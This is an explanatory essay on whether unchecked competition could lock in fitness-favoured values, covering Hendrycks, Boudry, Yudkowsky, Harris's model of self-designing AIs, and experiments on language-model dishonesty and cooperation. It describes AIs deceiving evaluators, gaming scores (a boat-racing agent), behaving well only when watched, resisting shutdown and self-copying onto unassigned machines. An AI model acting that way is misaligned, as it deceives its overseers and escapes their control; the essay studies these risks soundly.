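# Selection-driven lock-in: whether unchecked competition fixes the values that fitness favours

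## What would it mean for competition to lock in values?

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as its dominant values, becomes stable for a very long time or permanently. In the study of the long-term future, the concept bears on the common doubt that anything people do now will still have effects centuries later. Values, in this literature, are the aims that guide whoever holds power, whether people, firms, states or AI systems. Writers usually picture a dictator, or an AI system with fixed goals, gaining control of the world and preventing further change. Lock-in could also happen with nobody in control, if competition among many actors eliminated all values except those that help their holders survive and grow.

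Lukas Finnveden, in an interview cited in *What is lock-in?*, counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that defining lock-in as a state nobody can leave would miss the central cases, since a ruler who could change course but never will settles the future just as firmly as one who can't. He prefers a definition by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before it, but after it they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside. This definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the narrowing.

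### Two routes to stable values

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worried chiefly about an organisation that uses artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do almost all human work) to take over the world and make its own values permanent. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that the book mixed up two very different processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over and prevents deviations from its dictates. In the second, decentralised competition between evolving entities in a stable universe makes the fittest values the most common, without anyone taking over. The first process is designed lock-in, and the second is selection-driven lock-in.

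Hanson doubts the takeover story. He argues that immortality does not give stable values, since firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal and their values often change greatly, and software rots even though it never dies of old age. He grants that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under central bodies with the power to regulate competition. MacAskill also warns about competition. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he says that under a wholly laissez-faire approach cultural evolution would determine how the future goes, and the ideologies that bring the greatest military power would suppress the rest. The two men disagree mainly about which process to fear. In MacAskill's warning, one process leads to the other, because competition selects an ideology whose adherents then abolish competition.

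How lock-in comes about affects how it could be escaped. A ruler who designed a lock-in could in principle undo it. Under selection, every actor might dislike where things are heading, but any actor that changed course alone would lose ground to the rest.

Selection-driven lock-in also fits the definitions awkwardly. Forethought's essay focuses on path-dependent effects, meaning those that could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently. If competition would produce the same values from almost any starting point, then it was never open which values would win. A selection-driven lock-in can therefore be path-dependent only in whether anyone restrains the competition in time.

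### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The standard term for a world under one power is "singleton", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is wider than world government, since a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify as well as a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, and a moral code that enforced itself everywhere might too. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

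A multipolar world, by contrast, has several competing powers, none of which can control the others. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, draws much the same contrast between "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism".

Many people think a multipolar world keeps the future open, and Bostrom explains why. If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. If one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and flourishing neighbours may inspire a reform or a revolution. But some of these safeguards work through competition, and they correct failures to compete. A state that grows quickly by making its people miserable will not be overtaken because of their misery. Emigration and the example of neighbours do respond to what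 people want, although a state can close its borders and censor its news.

Having many powers also doesn't guarantee that competition will continue. Forethought's essay describes a world of strong defence-dominance, in which holding territory is so much easier than taking it that the balance of power could last indefinitely. Such a world has many powers but little conquest, so "multipolar" describes only the number of leading powers, not how much pressure they put on one another.

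### Selection and fitness

Selection is a change in a population's makeup that occurs because some inherited traits go with faster growth than others. It requires variation (members of the population differ), inheritance (copies, offspring or successors resemble their originals) and unequal growth that depends on the inherited differences. It does not require genes, but differences in growth due only to luck do not count as selection. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, mentions the card game War, which has winners but no hierarchy of players because chance decides every round.

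The fitness of a type of agent is the rate at which its copies, descendants or resources grow relative to those of other types. Software spreads when people or other programs copy it and give it more hardware to run on. A firm grows by reinvesting its profits or buying rivals, and its methods spread further if competitors imitate them. States and cultures grow through births, immigration, conquest and imitation. When one country adopts another's constitution, the mix of constitutions changes even though no state has gained a descendant, so fitness belongs to the type rather than the individual holder. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) similarly extends "reproductive success" to cover biological offspring, the duplication of uploads (human minds running as software) and the spread of forms of organisation.

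Selection can act at several of these levels at once. A country might use taxes and laws to protect leisurely ways of life among its own citizens. If this lowers its productivity, Bostrom argues, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", between that country and those that protect leisure less. Selection can take effect even before the country falls behind, since a government that foresees the outcome may drop the protection.

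Even a small handicap in growth can reduce a type to a tiny share of the total, given enough time. Suppose one type puts everything into growth and grows at rate *g*, while another gives up a share *c* of its growth to serve further aims and so grows at *g*(1 − *c*). Over a time *t*, the ratio of the fast type to the slow type grows by a factor of e^(*cgt*). For the fast type to go from 1% of the total to 99%, that ratio must rise 9,801-fold, which requires *cgt* to reach about 9.2. If *g* is 3% a year and *c* is one tenth, this takes about 3,100 years.

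In the same calculation, the fast type would have to multiply by a factor of about 10^40 over those 3,100 years, which no planet could accommodate. A higher growth rate would shorten the time but not change the factor. With a value cost of one half, the factor is about 10^8, which is far less implausible. So small handicaps can hardly decide the outcome through expansion alone. They can still decide it if, after total growth has slowed, holders of one set of values displace holders of another through bankruptcy, conquest, or death and replacement.

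Bostrom distinguishes two ways a type can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources to faster growers and die out, or it may keep its resources, and perhaps its numbers, while becoming a steadily smaller fraction of the whole. He regards both as disasters, but the difference matters a good deal for lock-in, because a type that survives with a small share still exists when circumstances change.

### Evolutionary futures

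In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the broader possibility an "evolutionary future", one that competition between actors drives "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". To qualify, the world must differ, persistently and significantly, from what the dominant actors would have made of it if they could have chosen its course before the competitive process began. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied does not count if those actors might have agreed to it. Not every kind of competition counts either, since firms may compete for customers and politicians for votes in a future that humanity has chosen, if somebody set up those contests for a purpose.

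Assadi's historical example is farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they replaced, and Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

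Under this definition, an unchosen future could still be worth choosing, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad it would be. This is sensible because someone can then accept that competition will decide the future and still welcome the result.

He describes two forms that such a future could take. In the first, competition might settle into a stable equilibrium that lasts indefinitely. Farming societies did not last in this way, because the industrial revolution transformed them in turn, but if technology one day stopped advancing, whatever practices were advantageous at that point could stay dominant. In the second, competition may change what the actors want, so that even if they later gain the power to halt it and choose a course, they would choose based on values it has already shaped. This second form could end in designed lock-in, with a singleton enforcing values that it sincerely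 holds but that came from selection.

An evolutionary future and selection-driven lock-in therefore overlap, but either can occur without the other. The spread of farming was unchosen but not locked in, since it did not last in its original form. Competition could also permanently fix values that people would have chosen anyway, which would be lock-in but not an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense.

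### How the idea developed

Hanson (1998) formalised the worry in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which models a wave of interstellar colonisation. The model assumes that colonists' values are diverse or mutable, that colonies are free to act on them, that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, and that the process has run for long enough. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the leading edge are those who travel at the highest sustainable average speed, whatever the first colonists wanted. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era determines which "personalities" prevail. Bostrom had meanwhile applied the argument to human evolution, with scenarios in which competition eliminates consciousness or leisure. Scott Alexander brought it to a wide readership in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which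 describes multipolar traps, where competitors gain by sacrificing some other value to the one thing they compete on. Dan Hendrycks applied the reasoning to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and he and his co-authors returned to it in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Carlsmith then distinguished two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay runs together. In the first, an arms race, all sides lose and would gain from an agreement. In the second, some agents value growth for its own sake, so no agreement to slow down is attractive to them, and agents who care about other things may be at a disadvantage.

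### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for selection-driven lock-in runs as follows.

1. Competition persists: several powers go on contending for resources, and none can stop the others.
2. Values vary among the competitors, and their copies, descendants or successors inherit them.
3. Some values cost growth, so that agents who act on them expand more slowly than they otherwise could.
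4. Nothing shields the holders of costly values from losing ground to faster growers.
5. The result lasts: once the fittest values dominate, nothing later dislodges them.

If all five hold, the values that fitness favours come to dominate and stay dominant, even though nobody decided they should. A reasonable person can deny any of the five.

Competition may end if life originating on Earth eventually forms a singleton, which Bostrom thought more likely than not. Inheritance may be weak, as it is in human families whose children reject their parents' convictions, or no new variation may arise if digital minds copy themselves without error. But error-free copying alone would not stop selection, because, as Bostrom points out, any agents bent on growth in the original population would multiply faithfully too. It's also possible that having other values does not slow an agent's growth. An agent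 with almost any long-term aim has reason to gather resources first and spend them later, and until then it may grow as fast as an agent that wants only to gather resources.

Countries today are partly shielded from competition. Assadi notes that many restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at an apparent cost to their economies, and have survived. He argues that this freedom may be temporary, because incomes are far above subsistence only for now, and because technology changes too fast for selection to fully shape institutions at any one technological level. In the longer run, he suggests, competition could be held back by a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

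Selection amounts to lock-in only if its result lasts, and that premise does not follow from the other four. A new technology can change which traits are fit, as the steam engine did for farming societies. There may also be no fittest type to settle on. Carlsmith observes that competitive advantage can run in loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A; a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Competition could then keep eliminating values indefinitely without any of them winning permanently.

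## Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

The three conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and unequal growth) come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI agents will meet all three, and that the agents that spread furthest will tend to be selfish. The first claim is fairly easy to accept, but the second needs much more argument, because selection could act on AI systems and still favour harmless ones.

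### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one, because armies, companies and private users will adapt models to different purposes and put different limits on them. Inheritance, which he calls retention, requires only some similarity between one version and the next. Developers create that similarity when they copy a model, train an existing one further, or reuse old data and architectures to train a new one from scratch. The agents spread unequally because people adopt and imitate some and drop others.

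An agent can spread by being useful or merely by appearing useful. One that has become entangled in a firm's daily operations is more likely to be running a year later than one that is easy to switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that may never break it, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner. None of this requires an agent to want to spread. A lion that kills cubs fathered by other males leaves more offspring without intending to. Hendrycks uses "selfish" in that sense, for behaviour that propagates an agent's own information, often at the expense of others.

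This definition of selfishness is very broad. It covers an AI system that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless, as well as AIs that treat one another generously and neglect only humans. "Selection favours selfish AIs" therefore comes close to "selection favours whatever spreads", which is true but tells us little. The more specific prediction, that deceiving people, gathering power and resisting shutdown will be among the traits that spread, could turn out to be false.

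Evolution has also produced altruism, and Hendrycks considers whether any of the usual explanations for it would protect humans. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, but AIs far more capable than people would gain as little from our help as we do from cooperating with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper gives up, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but it would protect humans only if mixed groups outperformed groups made up only of AIs, which would require the humans to add something.

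Moral reasoning might restrain a very intelligent agent, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect us only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and AIs that know them also act on them. Any of these could be true, but he would not stake humanity's future on all of them being true. For instance, an AI that reasoned its way to utilitarianism might conclude that replacing humans with digital minds would produce more pleasure from the same resources.

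His reciprocity argument applies only once people no longer have anything AIs need. Until then, selection could favour AIs that cooperate with humans, and the institutions people build in that period could affect what happens later.

Hendrycks expects the process to end in what he calls "fitness convergence". If AIs can edit their own values, the ones that come to value fitness above everything else will outcompete the ones that still care about beauty, pleasure or other people. He doesn't think this favours every kind of fanatic. An agent obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without the obsession, and an agent that hoards power for itself may spread less than one that gives some to its offspring.

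### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us whether selection acts, but not how strongly. For that, biologists use an equation published by George Price in the early 1970s. For a population that reproduces in rounds, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + E(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z* is the value of a trait in each agent, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one round to the next. An agent's fitness *f* is the number of copies it leaves, and *f̄* is the average of *f*. The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes in the trait during copying. In it, *z*′ is the average trait value among an agent's copies, and E is an average that weights each parent by the number of copies it leaves.

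Suppose half the agents carry a trait that earns them 10% more copies. Carriers then make up 110 of every 210 agents in the next round, so their share rises from 50% to 52.4%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance is 0.025/1.05, or about 0.024. If the advantage persists and copying is perfect, the share passes 99% after 49 rounds.

The second term can cancel this gain. If 5% of the carriers' copies lose the trait, carriers end the first round at 49.8%, slightly below where they began, so their 10% advantage does not accumulate.

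The equation holds by arithmetic for any population, whether of bacteria or software, so it cannot show that selfish AIs will win. Showing that would require evidence on how strongly selfishness is associated with being copied, and how faithfully AIs pass it on. Most replies to Hendrycks concern one of those two quantities.

### Breeding

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) summarises a reply to Hendrycks that Maarten Boudry wrote with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. Boudry grants that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, since there are many language models, they form lines of descent, and the market weeds out the weaker ones. But dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made most dogs meek and friendly, because a dog that attacks people usually dies or does not get to breed. Boudry thinks only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to produce selfishness. Developers,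 customers and regulators choose among AI systems, and when a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, its maker hurries to correct it.

In the terms of the Price equation, Boudry says the covariance between selfishness and copying is negative as long as people do the selecting. Hendrycks says competition makes it positive. He anticipated the breeding objection and answered that developers under competitive pressure choose what keeps them in business rather than what they would ideally want, and that a developer who breeds selfishness out may fall behind one who doesn't. For this reason he sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and holds that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

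That goes too far, since buyers' preferences are part of the competition and buyers often want safe products. Boudry points to airlines, which compete hard and have become much safer, and to Pan Am, whose security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. He argues that competition between states doesn't reward disloyal machines either, because no government wants weapons that might turn on it. His other example, nuclear power, fits less well. He credits its safety mainly to public fear of radiation and calls the resulting regulations draconian, which looks more like politics overriding the market.

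Breeders can select only on traits they can see, and Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Airline passengers can see when a plane has crashed, but a deceptive AI system may look exactly like an honest one. Hendrycks compares this to the cars that Volkswagen programmed to run cleanly during emissions tests and to pollute on the road. Regulators who thought they were selecting for low emissions were selecting for passing the test. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, partly because people inclined to them behave well when they expect to be caught.

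Boudry distinguishes breeding from uncontrolled selection with a criterion from biology, which says that an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were still domesticated when he wrote in February 2025, because people decided which models to build and release. An AI that copied itself onto computers nobody had assigned to it would be feral by this standard.

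But people can lose real control over which AI systems are reproduced well before any system escapes. Those who decide which model to release may be unable to see the trait that matters, or they may see it and be financially unable to reject the model. For example, a company may formally choose a more ruthless agent only because it would go bankrupt without it. Selection also acts on the companies, so those with scruples may not be choosing models for long. The better test of control is whether people can tell which traits they are selecting and can refuse them without being ruined.

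The two sides agree about a fully uncontrolled process. Boudry cites a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Boudry thinks superintelligent AIs that evolved this way might well want to dominate and might resist being switched off. After the exchange, he took evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worried less about evolution making AIs selfish but kept his other fears.

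### Copying too well to evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky had already questioned how much selection can do outside biology. Perry Metzger had claimed that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and Yudkowsky asked how strong that pressure is. DNA makes about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations it takes to spread. Another gene that depends on it can then arise. Complex organs need many such steps in sequence.

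Corporations copy themselves too inaccurately for natural selection to shape them much. A spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, since the chief executive can't be copied. If companies no longer resemble their ancestors from four generations earlier, the effects of any selection before then have been lost. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but it happens only once to each and explains little about the surviving firms, which are mostly the product of human design.

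Yudkowsky's hypothetical nanodevices have the opposite problem. They copy themselves from encrypted instructions, so changing a single bit scrambles the whole message. Errors therefore produce broken machines, and the working ones are identical. A rare inherited fault might still let one machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds when the others take 1,000. That advantage is only one part in a hundred million, and about 190 doublings would use up every atom in the solar system. After that, reproduction stops unless something keeps destroying machines and freeing their material. He concludes that large cumulative effects of selection require substantial variation, faithful inheritance over many generations, and frequent replacement of much of the population, all sustained for a long time.

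His essay does not discuss AI systems, which combine features of both his examples. A trained model is a file, and computers copy files exactly, so copying produces no variation for selection to act on. Variation comes from redesign. Each new model may differ from the last in thousands of ways, and its designers choose many of those differences.

This exposes a weakness in Hendrycks's account of inheritance. Hendrycks says that rapid development doesn't undermine retention because adjacent versions still resemble each other, but Yudkowsky's standard is stricter. If each version keeps 80% of the difference that selection made in the version before, only 11% remains after ten versions. Very fast redesign could therefore weaken selection, since traits that one round favours may not survive the next few redesigns.

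Selection-driven lock-in, however, does not need evolution to build anything complicated. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that one round of selection among existing variants can have enormous effects. A single self-replicating machine without a working off-switch could start an endless chain of copies. If one agent in a million holds a value that earns it 10% more copies per round, its type reaches half the population in about 145 rounds without any new mutations. As Bostrom noted, exact copying does not prevent this. It even helps, because the value is never lost in copying. So Yudkowsky's argument gives reason to doubt that AI systems will evolve elaborate new adaptations by accident, but much less reason to doubt that competition will select among the values designers have already given them.

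### When AIs design their successors

If redesign supplies the variation, it matters who does the redesigning. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a population in which current AIs propose their successors and humans decide how much computing power each line receives. Kenneth Harris, of University College London's Institute of Neurology, replaces the small, random and roughly reversible mutations of biology with one-way movement along an infinite tree of possible programs. The amount of program *n* in the next generation is

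*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*)

where *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* proposes *n* as its successor, and *f*ₘ is the computing power that people allot to the successors of *m*. People control *f*. They don't control *Q*, which depends only on what each program does when it runs.

In this model, if every program proposes a worse successor, fitness falls each generation and may approach zero. Selection favours programs whose descendants keep designing fit successors, so a program's own fitness does not determine its long-run success. Harris defines a program's "lineage exponent" as the long-run growth factor per generation of all its descendants. Suppose one program has a fitness of 1.5 but all its descendants have 0.9, while another has 1.0 and all its descendants have 1.1. After ten generations, the first lineage has shrunk to about 0.6 times its original size and the second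 has grown to about 2.4 times.

Harris adds two assumptions to make fitness rise reliably. Fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. He proves that average fitness then converges to the highest level any program in the tree can reach or approach. Locked programs also come to make up almost the whole population.

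That is almost literally lock-in, though partly by assumption, since locked copies can't change by definition. The theorem shows that fitness converges, but not that the mix of programs does, and Harris notes that in some cases the mix of lineages never settles. If two sets of values are equally fit, the proof gives no reason to expect one over the other. Without an upper limit on fitness, the convergence fails, because new and far fitter programs can keep outnumbering the old locked ones, and a large share of the new programs' own offspring may be useless.

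High fitness is good for people only if the fittest programs are also useful to them. Harris shows that if average usefulness varies continuously with fitness over a bounded range, expected usefulness converges to its level at maximum fitness, which could be high or low. This convergence is no longer guaranteed if one bad program can cause unlimited damage, because then even a tiny and shrinking share of less fit programs matters.

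For the result on deception, Harris assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. If evaluators reward capability with up to 10 units of computing power and successful deception with up to 2, then under the locking assumptions average fitness approaches 12, which requires both parts to approach their maximum. The population therefore becomes as capable as it can be, and deceptive to whatever degree brings the most computing power.

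This result depends on deception increasing fitness. If evaluators caught deception often enough and cut off the programs responsible, honest programs would score highest on that part of fitness, and by the same theorem selection would favour honesty. This is the same disagreement as the one between Boudry and Hendrycks, but the model narrows it. Humans control reproduction throughout the model, so the programs are fully domesticated by Boudry's criterion, yet selection can still favour deceiving the people in charge.

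Harris tentatively suggests allotting computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by misleading a human judge, but they could still exploit flaws in the scoring. Hendrycks describes an AI agent in a boat-racing game that collected more points by circling and hitting the same few targets than it could by finishing the course, all while crashing into other boats and catching fire. Objective scoring has another drawback that matters more for values. Whether a program's code runs is easy to score automatically, but whether the program cares about people is very hard to score that way. A purely automatic test would therefore leave caring to chance, or to whatever happens to go with a high score.

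The model leaves out a lot, as its author says. Its programs don't communicate or form coalitions, and they can't merge their code or adjust their designs in response to rivals and humans. The model therefore doesn't cover Hendrycks's worries about AIs that manipulate their overseers into giving up control.

### Passing on values

Unlike a lion, an AI that designs its own successors could foresee what selection will do to them, and it might build them to share its values exactly. If every agent could do this without any disadvantage, and could also grow as fast as its rivals whatever its aims, competition would stop changing which values are common. The values present at that point would then persist in the same proportions. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption concerns whether agents with other aims can match the growth of agents that aim only to expand. Even if they can, they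 still have to pass their values on to their successors.

An agent that wants its values to survive a handover to a more capable successor has to check that the successor shares them, which is likely to take time and resources. A rival that is content with any powerful successor can skip the check. If the check reduces each generation's growth by a tenth, the ratio of careful lines to careless ones falls to about half a percent of its starting value after 50 generations. Indifference to what successors want is the only attitude that has spread consistently by then. The careless lines may otherwise hold all sorts of values, none of which their founders chose.

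Spreading out creates the same difficulty, even without any redesign. An agent that can't be sure its distant copies will stay loyal has a reason to make fewer of them. Many countries have founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies became very powerful, an outcome that a more cautious founder would have prevented.

One proposed solution is to keep an agent's goals in a separate component and upgrade only the rest. Current AI systems have no such component, because training shapes their goals and abilities together. Even if engineers built one, a goal that refers to people or happiness could change meaning as the agent's picture of the world changed. It may well be possible to build a highly capable mind with almost any goal, as many writers on AI hold, but some goals might still be harder to pass on than others.

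An agent whose successors resemble it in nothing does not pass on even its indifference to whether they resemble it, so selection should favour some intermediate degree of faithfulness. That degree probably depends on how much is left to claim. While resources are unclaimed, whoever moves first gets most of them, and a lineage that stops to check its successors arrives late. Speed brings less advantage once the supply is fixed and already owned. Careful inheritance might therefore become common only after expansion ends, and it would then preserve the values of lineages that had put speed before checking their successors.

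## What have competing AI systems and their developers shown so far?

Direct evidence about competition among AI systems comes from a few experiments with language models and from what AI companies did in 2026. Three processes can produce similar-looking results. In selection among models, people copy some models or strategies more than others. In deliberate adaptation, a company that expects to lose ground changes its conduct beforehand. In a lasting change of values, those who hold power come to want different things and still want them after the competitive pressure ends. Only this third process would be lock-in, and most of the evidence so far concerns the other two.

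### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less honest when training rewards them for being preferred to a rival. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles, and instructed them to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

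They then had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for dishonesty. The results for text feedback follow, where a gain of zero means the trained model won half the time.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Dishonest messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
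| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate and still won more often.

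The paper's abstract makes the increases look larger than they are. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama under the simpler training method and the deception figure from Llama under text feedback. Under the simpler method, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches, or roughly one extra misleading pitch in 800.

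It is also unclear how much the dishonesty helped the models win. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% while its win rate barely changed. Selection would explain that increase only if misleading pitches won more often. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the change comes from the training itself, but El and Zou compare their trained models only with each other and with the untrained ones.

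The simulated audience is another limitation, although El and Zou checked one result with people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's product description 520 times (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But they only read descriptions and couldn't return a disappointing product or warn other buyers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish invented claims.

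When the researchers described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the trained models still won more often, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The kinds of dishonesty that spread therefore depend on who is choosing, as we would expect from Boudry's argument about breeding.

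El and Zou's experiment involved selection among messages within the training of a single model. It shows that choosing whatever is popular can spread dishonesty that nobody asked for. It doesn't show a lasting change of values, because El and Zou measured the models only on the tasks they were trained for. One trained model's sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. We can infer little from that false claim about what the model would do elsewhere, or whether further training would remove the habit.

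Developers can also block this kind of selection. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job because it involved elections. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Generations of language-model agents

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran a population of 12 agents through ten generations of selection. The agents played a game in which one player gives some of its resources to another, who receives twice the amount given. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources. No pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation, and donors saw a short record of how the recipient and its earlier partners had behaved. After 12 rounds in each generation, the richer half survived, and six new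 agents wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up cooperation in three of five runs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made weak gains, and several of its runs ended in collapse. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, cooperation declined in all five runs. When donors could also give up resources to destroy some of a recipient's, the Claude agents rarely used the option and became richer on average. The Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

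Small differences at the start may have determined whether the Claude runs succeeded. In the three that succeeded, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but path dependence of this kind would make early intervention worthwhile.

Selection was probably not the only cause of these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this is a change during copying rather than an effect of unequal success. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal, but if it holds up, these trends partly reflect how the developers trained each model rather than what the game rewarded.

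The experiment therefore shows selection among strategies, mixed with biased copying. Each run used a single model, so different models never competed with one another, and their weights (the numbers set during training) stayed the same. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own resources, and that goal stayed fixed over ten generations while the strategies changed.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put different companies' models in the same population of agents, which played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Over five phases, types that scored above average gained copies at the expense of the others.

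The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. If an opponent answers one defection by defecting forever, and *w* is the chance of another round, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*) points on average and steady defection earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well only if *w* is at least one half. The threat of retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation when the chance of ending is 10% or 25% (*w* = 0.9 or 0.75), but at 75% (*w* = 0.25) even permanent retaliation is too weak.

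Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance of the match ending after each move was 10%, in 77% when it was 25%, and in 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same three settings. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. In the one with the longest matches, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three and Gemini stayed at two. Another tournament with long matches also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All three companies' models survived it, and each cooperated more than 92% of the time.

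Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, and their reproduction rule exaggerated score differences to speed up selection, so the exact numbers of copies mean little. The contrast between short and long matches is more informative. Whether selection removed the trusting model depended on how long matches lasted, which the researchers controlled.

GPT-4o mini's elimination was selection among models. Gemini's switch to defection was adaptation, since each agent's prompt included the probability that the match would end, and Gemini's instruction to maximise its score stayed the same. This makes real competition harder to interpret, because an agent that behaves ruthlessly in a ruthless environment may have the same aim as when it cooperated, and might cooperate again if conditions improved. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models, so the results are a guide to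 how selection can work rather than to how current systems behave.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Companies can adapt to competition too. The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of capability.

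Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research.

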